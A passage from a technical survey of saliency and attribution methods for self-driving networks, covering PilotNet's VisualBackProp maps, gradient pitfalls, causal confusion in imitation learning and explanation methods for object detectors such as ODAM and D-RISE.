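| LRP | Changes little | Good | – | Affected in its basic form |

Grad-CAM has the best record, but its maps are coarse. The main studies behind the table did not test VisualBackProp. They all used classifiers, so the methods have to be tested separately on networks that output a steering angle.

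### When the scores change and the predictions do not

Gradient maps for classifiers have another weakness, which comes from the softmax. With class scores $f_1, \dots, f_C$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider what happens if someone adds the same function $g(x)$ of the image to every class score. The factor $e^{g(x)}$ then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels:

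$$\tilde{p}_i = \frac{e^{f_i + g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{f_i}}{e^{g} \sum_j e^{f_j}} = p_i, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \nabla \tilde f_i = \nabla f_i + \nabla g$$

Adding the same function $g$ of the image to every class score before the softmax leaves every prediction unchanged, but it can change the gradients of the scores arbitrarily. For example, if $g$ is a thousand times the brightness of the top left pixel, the gradient map for every class will highlight that pixel.

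*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered VGG19, another standard classifier, in this way. When Grad-CAM used the scores from before the softmax, it consistently highlighted the upper left corner of the test photographs instead of the football. When it used the probabilities from after the softmax, its maps were the same as before the alteration. Normal training is not designed to produce such a term, but it does not prevent one either, because the training error depends only on the probabilities.

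The obvious remedy is to differentiate the logarithm of the probability, which gives

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$$

Since the probabilities add up to 1, any $\nabla g$ cancels. But when the network is almost certain of class $i$, the two terms also nearly cancel, and noise can dominate what is left. The remedy also does not remove the problem entirely. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny, rapid ripple $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the training error changes the error by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its derivative by $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the derivative can change by 10. The ripple argument also applies to a steering network, but the cancellation argument does not, because a steering network has no softmax.

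Gradients often highlight the object in an image, which is surprising if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier's scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients reflect this hidden model. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, pushing the hidden model closer to the data or further away. They then removed the pixels that the gradients ranked lowest and measured the loss of accuracy. Gradients from the closer versions were better at identifying unimportant pixels. They even identified the unmodified network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. Such maps probably contain a good deal of information about the data, since they came from a different network. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore advise against using gradients of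 class scores, and recommend that removal tests measure changes in probabilities or accuracy rather than in class scores.

### What a complete map cannot guarantee

Completeness makes the scores of integrated gradients add up to a known total, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this property makes some practical questions harder to answer. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular version of the averaging method from economics.

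Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls when one feature changes slightly, or whether it responds to that feature at all. The theorem makes two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about, as a black image does for almost any photograph. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple bends elsewhere, and ReLU networks of moderate size are. Then for any rule that draws the conclusion from the feature's score,

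$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the rate at which the rule correctly keeps the default hypothesis, and sensitivity is the rate at which it correctly rejects it. Each rate is taken for the least favourable model. A coin toss that ignores the map achieves equality.

An attribution score that satisfies completeness may not show how a model responds to small changes in its input. For a model $f$ with a single input $x$, a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1, completeness requires the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B rises from 0 to 1.2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls with slope −1, passing through 1.0 at $x = 1$. Both get a score of 1, but raising $x$ slightly above 1 increases A's output and decreases B's. The score depends on the whole range from baseline to input, while the user asked about the model's behavior near the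 input.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks are not a random sample of everything that ReLUs can express. But Bilodeau and colleagues give some evidence that the problem is not confined to contrived models. For the simple family $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope for more than a quarter of the models. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets and compared what the maps implied with the results of changing the features. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The image experiments, however, changed only one pixel at a time, by up to about a tenth of its range. The theorem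 extends to groups of features, but these experiments did not test changes to hundreds of pixels at once, which is what an engineer needs to know about when asking whether a car reacts to a lane marking.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a related limit for rankings of features. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two neighbouring pixels carry almost the same information, one trained network may rely on the left pixel and another, equally accurate, on the right. A ranking that is faithful to each network changes when engineers retrain, while one that stays the same is wrong about one of the two networks. Calling the pixels a tie avoids the conflict but makes the ranking incomplete, because it no longer orders every pair. The theorem does not rule out a faithful map of one fixed network, but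 a map made before a software update may not hold after it, even if accuracy has not changed.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient shows without error whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the change is small enough. For a linear model, most methods give the right answer. For larger changes, they recommend testing the network directly by varying the feature and recording the output. For example, varying a watermark in an X-ray can show whether the diagnosis depends on it. This takes many runs, and someone has to decide in advance which feature to vary and over what range. A saliency map can help to choose which features to try first.

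## Which parts of the road image steer the car

The best-known saliency maps in driving come from PilotNet, a CNN that NVIDIA trained to steer a car using images from one front-facing camera. NVIDIA's engineers computed the maps without gradients, then checked them by changing the input and recording the output, much as Bilodeau and colleagues later recommended.

### PilotNet

PilotNet is an end-to-end driving network, so it has no separate module for finding lanes or other cars. Its training data, described by Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues (2017) in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, pair single video frames with the steering command that a human driver gave at that moment. The engineers add altered frames that simulate a car that has drifted off centre or points the wrong way, each paired with a command that brings the car back to the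 middle of the lane. Without these frames, the training data would only show the road as a good driver sees it. Once the network steers, its own errors lead to views that the recordings do not contain, which Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) call the distribution shift problem in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*.

The network has nine layers. The first rescales the pixel values in a fixed way. Five convolutional layers follow, three with 5 by 5 filters that move two steps at a time and two with 3 by 3 filters that move one step at a time. Three fully connected layers then reduce the result to a single number, the inverse turning radius $1/r$. On a straight road $r$ is infinite but $1/r$ is 0, and a bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02. Unlike the steering wheel angle, this number does not depend on the car's geometry.

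The engineers meant the convolutional layers to extract features and the fully connected layers to act as the controller. But Bojarski and colleagues caution that there is no hard boundary between these roles, because training adjusts all the layers together.

### VisualBackProp step by step

The maps come from a method that NVIDIA built as a debugging tool. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) describes it in full. Intuitively, the feature maps of deep layers should contain mostly relevant information, but they are coarse. The feature maps of shallow layers are finer but also respond to much that is irrelevant to steering. Multiplying them together should keep the fine detail only where the deep layers also respond.

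1. Run the image through the network, which the car has to do anyway, and keep the feature maps of every convolutional layer after the ReLU.
2. Average the feature maps within each layer, which leaves one map per layer.
3. Enlarge the deepest averaged map to the size of the map below it. Each value spreads over the patch that the layer's filter covered, and values add up where patches overlap.
4. Multiply the enlarged map, position by position, by the averaged map of the layer below.
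5. Enlarge the product and multiply again, layer by layer, until the map is the size of the input. Then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

In an example with a single row of pixels, the deepest averaged map has two cells, $(0, 3)$. Its filter is two cells wide and moves two steps at a time, so the enlarged map is $(0, 0, 3, 3)$. If the averaged map below is $(5, 1, 1, 4)$, the product is $(0, 0, 3, 12)$, or $(0, 0, 0.25, 1)$ after rescaling. The 5, the strongest response in the shallow layer, becomes 0 because nothing deeper responded at that position.

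VisualBackProp therefore passes activations back through the network, whereas the gradient methods pass back derivatives. Bojarski and colleagues defend this choice on the ground that a large gradient can belong to a pixel that contributes little. They define the contribution of a pixel $X$ with value $\gamma(X)$ as a sum over all paths $P$ from that pixel to the last convolutional layer, and they compare it with the score that VisualBackProp computes:

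$$\phi(X) = \gamma(X) \sum_{P} \prod_{e \in P} \frac{a_e}{a_e + b_e}\, w_e, \qquad \phi_{\mathrm{VBP}}(X) = c\,\gamma(X) \sum_{P} \prod_{e \in P} a_e$$

Here $a_e$ is the activation of the unit at the end of connection $e$, $b_e$ is that unit's constant term, $w_e$ is the weight of the connection and $c$ is a fixed number. The second formula leaves out the weights. Bojarski and colleagues argue that the two formulas differ little when the filters are small, because few paths then lead from any one pixel. That argument seems weak, since a weight can be zero or negative. As long as the next unit is active for some other reason, a unit with an activation of 2 counts the same whether the next layer multiplies it by 1, 0 or −1.

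VisualBackProp's advantage is speed. On a GeForce GTX 970M graphics processor, it took 2.0 milliseconds on average to produce a map, compared with 24.6 milliseconds for LRP. A camera recording 30 frames a second delivers an image every 33 milliseconds, so on that processor LRP would use about three quarters of the available time and VisualBackProp about 6 percent. NVIDIA could show the map on a monitor in its test car during the drive.

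### What the maps marked

Bojarski and colleagues show PilotNet's maps for several kinds of road. On a street with painted lanes, the map marks the solid and dashed lines and the bases of other cars, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a street without markings, it marks the parked cars, which show where the road ends. On a third road, it marks the grass along the edge. In another frame, it marks a partly hidden construction vehicle on the right. The engineers knew of no such vehicle in the training data, at least not in that position.

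These are a few selected frames, and there is no count of how often the maps look like this. Lane lines, the undersides of cars and the border between grass and asphalt are also sharp changes in brightness, which any edge detector would find. The crosswalk is more informative because the map doesn't highlight that line, which an edge detector would have marked.

*VisualBackProp* reports a similar pattern for two other networks, which NVIDIA trained on 190,000 greyscale frames released by Udacity, an online education company, and tested on another 20,000. Over 32 passes through the data, the maps came to focus on the lane markings. In one pair of consecutive frames, the left marking disappears and the map shifts to the right one. Some maps look less sensible, such as one that highlights other cars instead of the lane markings. On a sharp turn where the network was wrong by 20.74 degrees, Bojarski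 and colleagues note that the map highlighted a poor cue. ThirdEye, a later system, tries to predict driving failures from this kind of pattern.

### The layers that VisualBackProp leaves out

VisualBackProp starts at the last convolutional layer and works backwards, so it never uses the fully connected layers. Write $A_1, \dots, A_5$ for the outputs of PilotNet's convolutional layers and $g$ for everything after them. The steering command and the map are then

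$$y = g(A_5), \qquad M = M(A_1, \dots, A_5)$$

and $g$ does not appear in the formula for $M$. An engineer could replace $g$ with $-g$, and the car would turn left wherever it should turn right. The map would still mark the lane lines. If $g$ were a constant, nothing in the image would affect the steering at all, and the map would again be the same. For a network that outputs both a steering command and a speed, the method gives one map for both.

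The randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues randomises a network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output. VisualBackProp's map would stay identical until the test reached the convolutional layers, which can hold a small share of the weights. Going by the layer sizes in *VisualBackProp*, the larger of the two Udacity networks has about 3.26 million weights, 2.75 million of them in its fully connected layers.

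It is reasonable to leave out the fully connected layers because training adjusts the convolutional layers to reduce the steering error, so features that don't help with steering are unlikely to remain in the last convolutional layer. The comparison with LRP, which does pass through the fully connected layers, gives some support, since Bojarski and colleagues found its maps very similar to their own. If the fully connected layers of those two networks had discarded most of what they received, the two methods should have produced different maps. But Bojarski and colleagues compared the maps by eye, and they say that no standard measure exists for this purpose.

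### Shifting the marked regions

Bojarski and colleagues tested the maps more directly by moving parts of the image. They put every pixel whose score exceeded a threshold into one class and widened the resulting regions by 30 pixels, because units in deeper layers respond to ever larger areas of the input. They chose that width by experiment. All remaining pixels formed the background. They then fed PilotNet three kinds of altered image, in which they had shifted

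- the marked regions alone, with the background in place,
- the background alone, with the marked regions in place,
- the whole image.

Shifting the marked regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. Bojarski and colleagues plot these results but do not give the slopes as numbers.

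Moving a region has advantages over deleting it. A shifted road looks roughly like the view from an off-centre car, and PilotNet's training data included such views paired with corrective steering commands. The shift leaves a seam between the moved and unmoved parts, but the seam is in the same place whichever part moves, so it can't easily explain why one shift had a large effect and the other a small one.

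The test partly answers the objection about the fully connected layers. The steering command passes through every layer, so if those layers had ignored the marked regions, moving the regions would not have changed the steering. In PilotNet as NVIDIA had trained it, the marked regions together controlled most of the steering, which could not have been established from the map alone. If engineers retrain the last three layers, the map stays the same but the test result may change, so they have to run the test again.

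The 30-pixel margin also makes the result less precise than it looks. A lane line 5 pixels wide becomes a band 65 pixels wide, which includes a lot of plain road. Bojarski and colleagues do not report what happens when they shift random regions of the same total area, or regions chosen by an edge detector, which would be the natural comparisons. The test also moves all the marked regions together, so it does not show how much each one contributes, or whether the construction vehicle has any effect beyond that of the lane lines.

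### Masking one region at a time

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) tests image regions separately. Its network uses five convolutional layers like PilotNet's to turn an image of 80 by 160 pixels into a grid of 10 by 20 positions, each with 64 feature values. A recurrent part, which carries information from frame to frame, then computes a score for each of the 200 positions, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The network multiplies the features at each position by their weight before it predicts the inverse turning radius. Its predictions were about as accurate as those of a plain network of PilotNet's type. On recordings from Comma.ai, the average test error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on a training setting, and 2.54 degrees for the plain network.

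A region can have a high attention weight without affecting the steering, because the attention stage has to pass on anything that might matter. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes where road signs often stand. The later layers need those features to determine that there is no sign. Kim and Canny therefore filter the attention map.

1. Enlarge the map of weights to the size of the image and blur it.
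2. Scatter 500 random points over the image, more densely where the weights are higher.
3. Group nearby points into clusters and drop isolated ones.
4. Draw a convex outline around each cluster, set every pixel inside it to zero and run the network again.
5. Keep the cluster only if the masking affected the prediction.

The study used more than 1.2 million video frames, about 16 hours of driving, from Comma.ai, Udacity and a research centre at Berkeley. In the Comma.ai recordings, 62 percent of the attended regions had no effect on the steering, and in the Berkeley recordings 58 percent had none. Reading the raw attention map as an explanation would therefore have been wrong for more than half of its regions.

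This filter can make both errors. Setting pixels to zero puts a black patch on the road, and the steering may react to the patch because it is strange, as Hooker and colleagues found with photographs full of grey holes. The filter can also discard regions that matter. Suppose a network can keep its lane by either marking alone, as the Udacity network seemed to do when its left marking disappeared. Masking just one marking then changes nothing, so the filter discards both, although masking them together would send the car off course. Kim and Canny also describe the criterion in two ways, as an effect on the output and as a loss of accuracy. These can give different results, because masking a region that misleads the network changes the output but improves the accuracy.

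### When the network relies on an effect of braking

Kim and Canny call a region causal if it affects the network's output, but a network can be wrong to rely on such a region. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose camera sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking so well that a network can get a low training error by braking only when the light is on. This network fails on the road because the light stays off until something applies the brake. A network with the same design drives well if it never sees the dashboard, because it has to learn from pedestrians in front of the car instead.

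The lamp is a spurious feature, one that predicts the right action without being a reason for it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the same case as having a hidden common cause, the hazard on the road, which makes the driver brake and so turns on the lamp. De Haan and colleagues use interventions to distinguish a predictor of braking from a reason for it. The probability of braking given that the lamp is lit, $p(A \mid X = 1)$, is high in the recordings, and ordinary training fits only this probability. The probability of braking after someone switches the lamp on by hand, $p(A \mid do(X = 1))$, is no higher than usual, because a human driver does not brake in response to the lamp.

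The brake light is a thought experiment. For their actual tests, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input of networks that learned to play Atari games and solve simple control tasks. In the games, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. The extra information made the networks need far more demonstrations or fail outright. In Pong, the network that could see the number predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than the other network did, and then played worse. They also reproduce results by Wang and colleagues for networks that learned to drive in the video game GTA V, with and without the car's own past positions as input:

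| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

De Haan and colleagues read these figures as strong evidence of causal confusion. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but nobody checked what the network that received past positions had relied on.

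A saliency map can sometimes reveal that the network relies on the lamp. When the lamp is lit and the network brakes, a faithful map marks the lamp, and any engineer would see the problem. The dangerous frame is one in which a pedestrian is ahead, the lamp is dark and the network fails to brake. Kim and Canny's filter tests regions by blacking them out, which changes almost nothing when the lamp is already dark, so the filter would discard the lamp even though it explains the failure. VisualBackProp would probably leave the lamp unmarked as well, because a dark lamp produces little activation. The plain gradient has a better chance of marking it, since brightening those few pixels would make the car brake. Maps also can't help much when the misleading input has no location in the image. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) addresses the inertia problem, in which a driving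 network that copies an expert tends to stay stopped once it has stopped. The misleading input there is the car's own recent speed.

De Haan and colleagues propose to search for the right inputs by experiment. If a scene consists of $n$ separate factors, such as the lamp, the pedestrian and the lane, and each either is or is not a cause of the expert's action, there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. They train one network on randomly chosen subsets of the factors, which gives them a policy for every subset. They then either ask an expert what to do in the situations where these policies disagree most, or let the policies act and keep the subset that earns the highest reward. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* objects that the method's complexity grows exponentially with the number of factors. With 30 factors there are more than a billion subsets. Training a single network avoids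 going through them one by one, but random draws cover a smaller share of them as $n$ grows. The method also needs the factors as separate variables, but a camera provides only pixels.

### Comparing CNNs with liquid networks

Researchers have also used saliency maps to argue that one kind of network is better than another. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues replaced the large controller of a driving network with a very small one in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020). The small controller's neurons follow differential equations, and such networks are called liquid because the neurons' response times vary with the input. Grosu writes in *Neural circuit policies* that the controller has 19 neurons with 253 connections, and that it receives 32 features extracted from the camera image. Hasani told AIhub in *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control*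 (2020) that the network concentrates on the curbside and the horizon, and that this is "unique among artificial intelligence systems".

The claim of uniqueness is hard to reconcile with PilotNet, whose maps marked the grass at the edge of the road. Such a comparison also depends on the method used to compute the maps. VisualBackProp uses only the convolutional layers, and the liquid neurons come after those. It would therefore produce identical maps for two controllers attached to the same convolutional layers, however differently they steered. If each controller has its own convolutional layers, trained along with it, the maps can differ, but they then show how the controller affected the learning of features, not which features it uses. The controller's small size is a separate advantage, since a person can trace 253 connections by hand but not two million.

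In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) moved the comparison to drones. The networks learned from human demonstrations to fly to a target, then had to do so in scenery unlike that of the training flights. MIT EECS's *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks* lists forests and cities among the new settings, along with added noise, rotation and partly hidden views, and reports that the liquid networks outperformed many of their competitors. These flights are better evidence of what a network relies on than a saliency map would be, because a network that had relied on the trees behind the target should fail when the trees are gone. Changing the scenery is therefore a large-scale intervention test.

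Hasani makes a stronger claim in a 2021 MIT News article, saying that these networks reason "in a causal way". If that means they rely on the target rather than the scenery, the flights support it for the changes the team tried. A saliency map that marks the target adds little evidence, because it shows where the network's features respond but doesn't distinguish a cause of the expert's action from something that merely accompanies it.

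At least one system bases a decision on a saliency map. MIT's *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* (2023) describes Air-Guardian, which compares a pilot's gaze, recorded by an eye tracker, with the map of a neural network that can also fly the aircraft. If the two agree, the pilot keeps control, and if the pilot seems to have missed something, the network takes over. An unfaithful map could therefore cause the system to take control from an attentive pilot. Disagreement between gaze and map is also normal, as Selvaraju and colleagues found when they compared Grad-CAM maps with where people looked.

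### Gradient maps and guided attention since 2020

In 2020, Tampuu and colleagues found no notable application of gradient-based saliency in end-to-end driving, although the method takes little compute and is popular in other fields. This may be partly because VisualBackProp was already available and ran in real time.

Gradient maps have since appeared in research on driving in simulation. One approach trains a copy of a finished driving network with an added penalty on its input gradients, so that a single backward pass gives a clean map. The map explains the copy, and it explains the original only to the extent that both networks rely on the same things. Duckietown, a robotics platform that runs small model cars, describes an alternative that its developers compared with gradient maps. A second network is trained to produce, for each image, the smallest mask that keeps the driving network's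 behavior the same when it receives only the masked image. Because the mask is trained to preserve the final action, it depends on every layer of the driving network, unlike VisualBackProp's map.

Other researchers have stopped asking where a network's attention falls and have tried to determine it in training. Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, worked with CIL++, a driving network that combines convolutional layers with a transformer, a type of network built around attention weights. Even when CIL++ drove perfectly, they could make no sense of its attention maps. They therefore added a term to the training error that compares the attention $A_j$ at each position $j$ with a target $M_j$:

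$$L_{\text{att}} = \sum_j M_j \log \frac{M_j}{A_j}$$

The formula leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero. The target covers vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders within 20 or 40 metres of the car. If the target puts half its weight on each of two positions and the attention does the same, the term is 0. If the attention puts only 0.1 on each of them and the rest elsewhere, the term is $\log 5$, or about 1.6. Porres and colleagues gave this term ten times the weight of the error in the driving commands.

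The effect was large when data were scarce. With 14 hours of recordings from one simulated town, the share of routes that the car completed in another town rose from 41 to 79 percent, and with 4 hours it rose from 16 to 65 percent. With 55 hours from six towns, it rose only from 70 to 73 percent, which is within the variation between repeated runs, but the car's infraction score improved from 0.51 to 0.70, where 1 means no infractions. The method needs the targets only during training. A rival approach multiplies the camera image by a predicted mask, so it also needs the mask while driving. With 14 hours of recordings, it completed 66 percent of routes.

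All of these drives took place in CARLA, a driving simulator that tracks the position of every object and can supply perfect targets. When Porres and colleagues added realistic noise to the targets, the success rate with 14 hours fell from 79 to 71 percent, still far above 41 percent. It is less clear that attention caused the improvement. The targets also identify which pixels belong to cars and lanes, and a network trained to label those objects as a side task might have improved too.

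Guided training also weakens the attention map as evidence. After training, the maps clearly outlined cars and lane markings, but the training error had favored maps that did so. The layers after the attention stage can still give little weight to a pedestrian that the map marks brightly. To check whether they do, an engineer would have to mask the pedestrian, as Kim and Canny did, and see whether the car still brakes.

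*GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze as the guide and specifically targets causal confusion. Gaze suits the brake-light example because a driver who brakes for a pedestrian is normally looking at the pedestrian, not the dashboard. It is a less reliable guide to lane markings, which an experienced driver can follow with peripheral vision.

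## Diagnosing errors in sign, pedestrian and vehicle recognition

PilotNet outputs one number per frame, so there is little doubt about what its saliency map should explain. Many driving systems instead have a separate perception stage, in which an object detector finds cars, pedestrians and signs and passes a list of them to a planner. Each object in the list has a rectangular box and a class such as "pedestrian". An engineer who wants to know why the detector made a mistake first has to decide which of its many output numbers to explain.

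### One detection, many numbers

Wörmann and colleagues distinguish one-stage detectors, such as YOLO, from two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN. One-stage detectors predict boxes and classes in a single pass, while two-stage detectors first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each region, which is slower but usually more accurate. Both produce far more candidate boxes than there are objects, so the software drops candidates with low confidence and, in a step called non-maximum suppression, deletes any box that largely overlaps a more confident one.

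Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, write each candidate as a vector:

$$d = \big[(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2),\; O,\; (p_1, \dots, p_C)\big]$$

The first four numbers are the corners of the box, $O$ is the probability that the box contains any object, and the rest are the probabilities of the $C$ classes. With 80 classes, each candidate has 85 numbers, each with its own gradient map. The gradient of the pedestrian probability shows which pixels affect the classification. The gradient of $y_2$ shows which pixels affect the position of the box's bottom edge, which matters if the planner estimates distance from where the box meets the road.

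*ODSmoothGrad* (Gwon and Howell, 2023) applies SmoothGrad to both the class scores and the box coordinates that a detector outputs. The maps can help diagnose a badly placed box. *DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining detectors, gives the example of a poorly fitting box around a cat, where the map for the bottom edge highlighted the end of the tail. None of these maps covers non-maximum suppression, the step that removes overlapping boxes. If that step deletes a correct box because two pedestrians overlap, the gradient of the surviving box does not show it.

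### Why Grad-CAM merges pedestrians

Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight, the average over all positions of the score's gradient with respect to that map. Suppose a feature map responds to legs and has an activation of 4 at each of two pedestrians. The score for detecting the left pedestrian has a gradient of 0.5 at that pedestrian and 0 at the right one. The average over these two positions is 0.25, so the feature map adds $0.25 \times 4 = 1$ to the saliency map at both pedestrians, although the right one had no effect on the score.

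Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, solve this by keeping a separate weight for each position. For any number $Y$ that belongs to one detection, they compute

$$w_k = \Phi\left(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k}\right), \qquad H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k \circ A^k\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is a slight blur that reduces noise and $\circ$ multiplies position by position. Without the blur, the example gives 2 at the left pedestrian and 0 at the right one. In their maps, the class score tends to depend on the middle of an object and the box coordinates on its outer parts.

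They compared the method with Grad-CAM and with D-RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, which uses no gradients. D-RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks, runs the detector on each masked copy and looks for the candidate most similar to the detection in question. The map is the sum of the masks, weighted by this similarity:

$$s = \mathrm{IoU} \times \cos(P_t, P_j) \times O_j$$

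IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the cosine compares their class probabilities. With an IoU of 0.8, a cosine of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5, the similarity is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36.

The table shows results for the one-stage detector FCOS on COCO (everyday photographs) and CrowdHuman (crowd scenes). The deletion and insertion columns give areas under the detector's confidence curve.

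| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Brightest point inside the right box, COCO | The same, CrowdHuman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 92.79 | 36.78 | 26.7% | 15.7% |
| D-RISE | 73.35 | 43.35 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| ODAM | 72.68 | 50.33 | 91.9% | 95.5% |

D-RISE does badly on CrowdHuman because the dataset has only one class, so the class probabilities hardly help to match candidates. ODAM is also much faster. It takes about 2 milliseconds per detection, while D-RISE with 5,000 masks takes about 3 minutes per image.

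The last two columns assume that the detector relies only on the object, which is often false. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a detector used a tap outside the sink's box to find the sink. A faithful map would highlight the tap and so score poorly in those columns. The deletion and insertion scores don't make this assumption, and on deletion ODAM is barely ahead of D-RISE. Zhao and Chan found the same conflict when they trained a detector to keep its maps for different objects apart. The maps separated people better, but the insertion score fell from 50.33 to 46.66.

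The choice of detector matters too. When *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* randomized the weights of several detectors, EfficientDet-D0 passed more of the tests than the older SSD and Faster R-CNN. Some gradient maps for Faster R-CNN kept large checkerboard patterns as the weights became random.

### When the detector misses a pedestrian

The most dangerous error is missing a pedestrian. The detector's final list then has no entry for that person, and therefore no score to differentiate. Petsiuk and colleagues conclude that gradient methods cannot explain missed objects, while D-RISE can, because its target need not come from the detector. An engineer can specify the true box, set the probability of "pedestrian" to 1 and look for the parts of the image that bring the detector's candidate detections closest to this target. *BSED* (2023), which divides the detection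 score among parts of the image using Shapley values, an averaging scheme from economics, handles a missed person in the same way.

The claim about gradients seems too strong, since the detector usually has a candidate box near the pedestrian that it later discarded. *DExT* explains the output box closest to the true one. In one of its examples, EfficientDet-D0 had classified this box as background, but "person" was the second most probable class, and the score for "person" has a gradient like any other. In another, the saliency map for a missed motorcycle highlighted the tank and the right throttle.

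Such a map can help locate the fault. Petsiuk and colleagues reason that if it marks sensible parts of the object, the network has learned the right features and the error probably arose later, for instance in non-maximum suppression. If it marks nothing relevant, the network may never have learned those features. But software often rescales a map so that its brightest point is 1, which can make noise look like evidence, so engineers should also check how large the scores were before rescaling.

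A map of positive evidence may also omit the cause of the miss. Something nearby can lower a pedestrian's score, but Grad-CAM and ODAM both discard negative totals. *BSED* keeps both positive and negative values. In one of its examples, YOLOv5s's box around a cat also included reflections from a nearby car. Masking a few pixels led the detector to draw an accurate box, which is direct evidence that those pixels contributed to the error.

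Another option is to differentiate the training error, which compares the detector's output with the true boxes. Choi and Tian (2023), in *Visual Saliency-Guided Channel Pruning for Deep Visual Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, do this on KITTI, a set of road images, to decide which feature maps to remove from a detector. They removed 40.2 percent of the parameters of YOLOX-S, and after further training its mean average precision, a standard measure of detector accuracy, rose from 87.3 to 89.1 percent. They give gradients full weight inside the true boxes, less weight around them and none elsewhere, so the saliency scores can't reveal that a detector relies on something far from the object.

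All of these workarounds need the pedestrian's true location, which is available in a labelled test set but not in a car on the road.

### Clustering the heat maps

Even a perfect saliency map explains only one image. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that heat maps of single predictions cannot show that a network consistently avoids a spurious feature. Nobody can inspect thousands of maps with equal care, so in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used software to sort them. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, has four steps.

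1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Measure how similar each pair of maps is.
3. Treat the images as points joined by links, with stronger links between more similar maps, and split them where the links are weak. The eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links indicate the number of groups. Two groups with no links between them, for example, give two eigenvalues of exactly zero.
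4. Look at a few maps from each group.

They applied it to a classifier for PASCAL VOC, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and found four strategies for recognising horses. One group of maps marked the horse and rider, and another marked hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two marked a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" score, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". This classifier was an older type that uses Fisher vectors, not a neural network. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network they tested alongside it.

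The neural network had a different flaw, having learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the photographs. The software added this padding because the network accepted only square images. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed the flaw when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by eye, and found it only through the clusters. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

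*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended the method to larger datasets by plotting the images as points on a plane, so that a person can see the groups. Clusters do not always reveal a flaw. Petsiuk and colleagues clustered their detector maps for COCO and found nothing anomalous.

### HUDD

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, used clustering to debug networks for cars. They worked with IEE, which makes sensors for car interiors. Their method, HUDD, uses LRP rather than gradients and clusters only the images that the network gets wrong.

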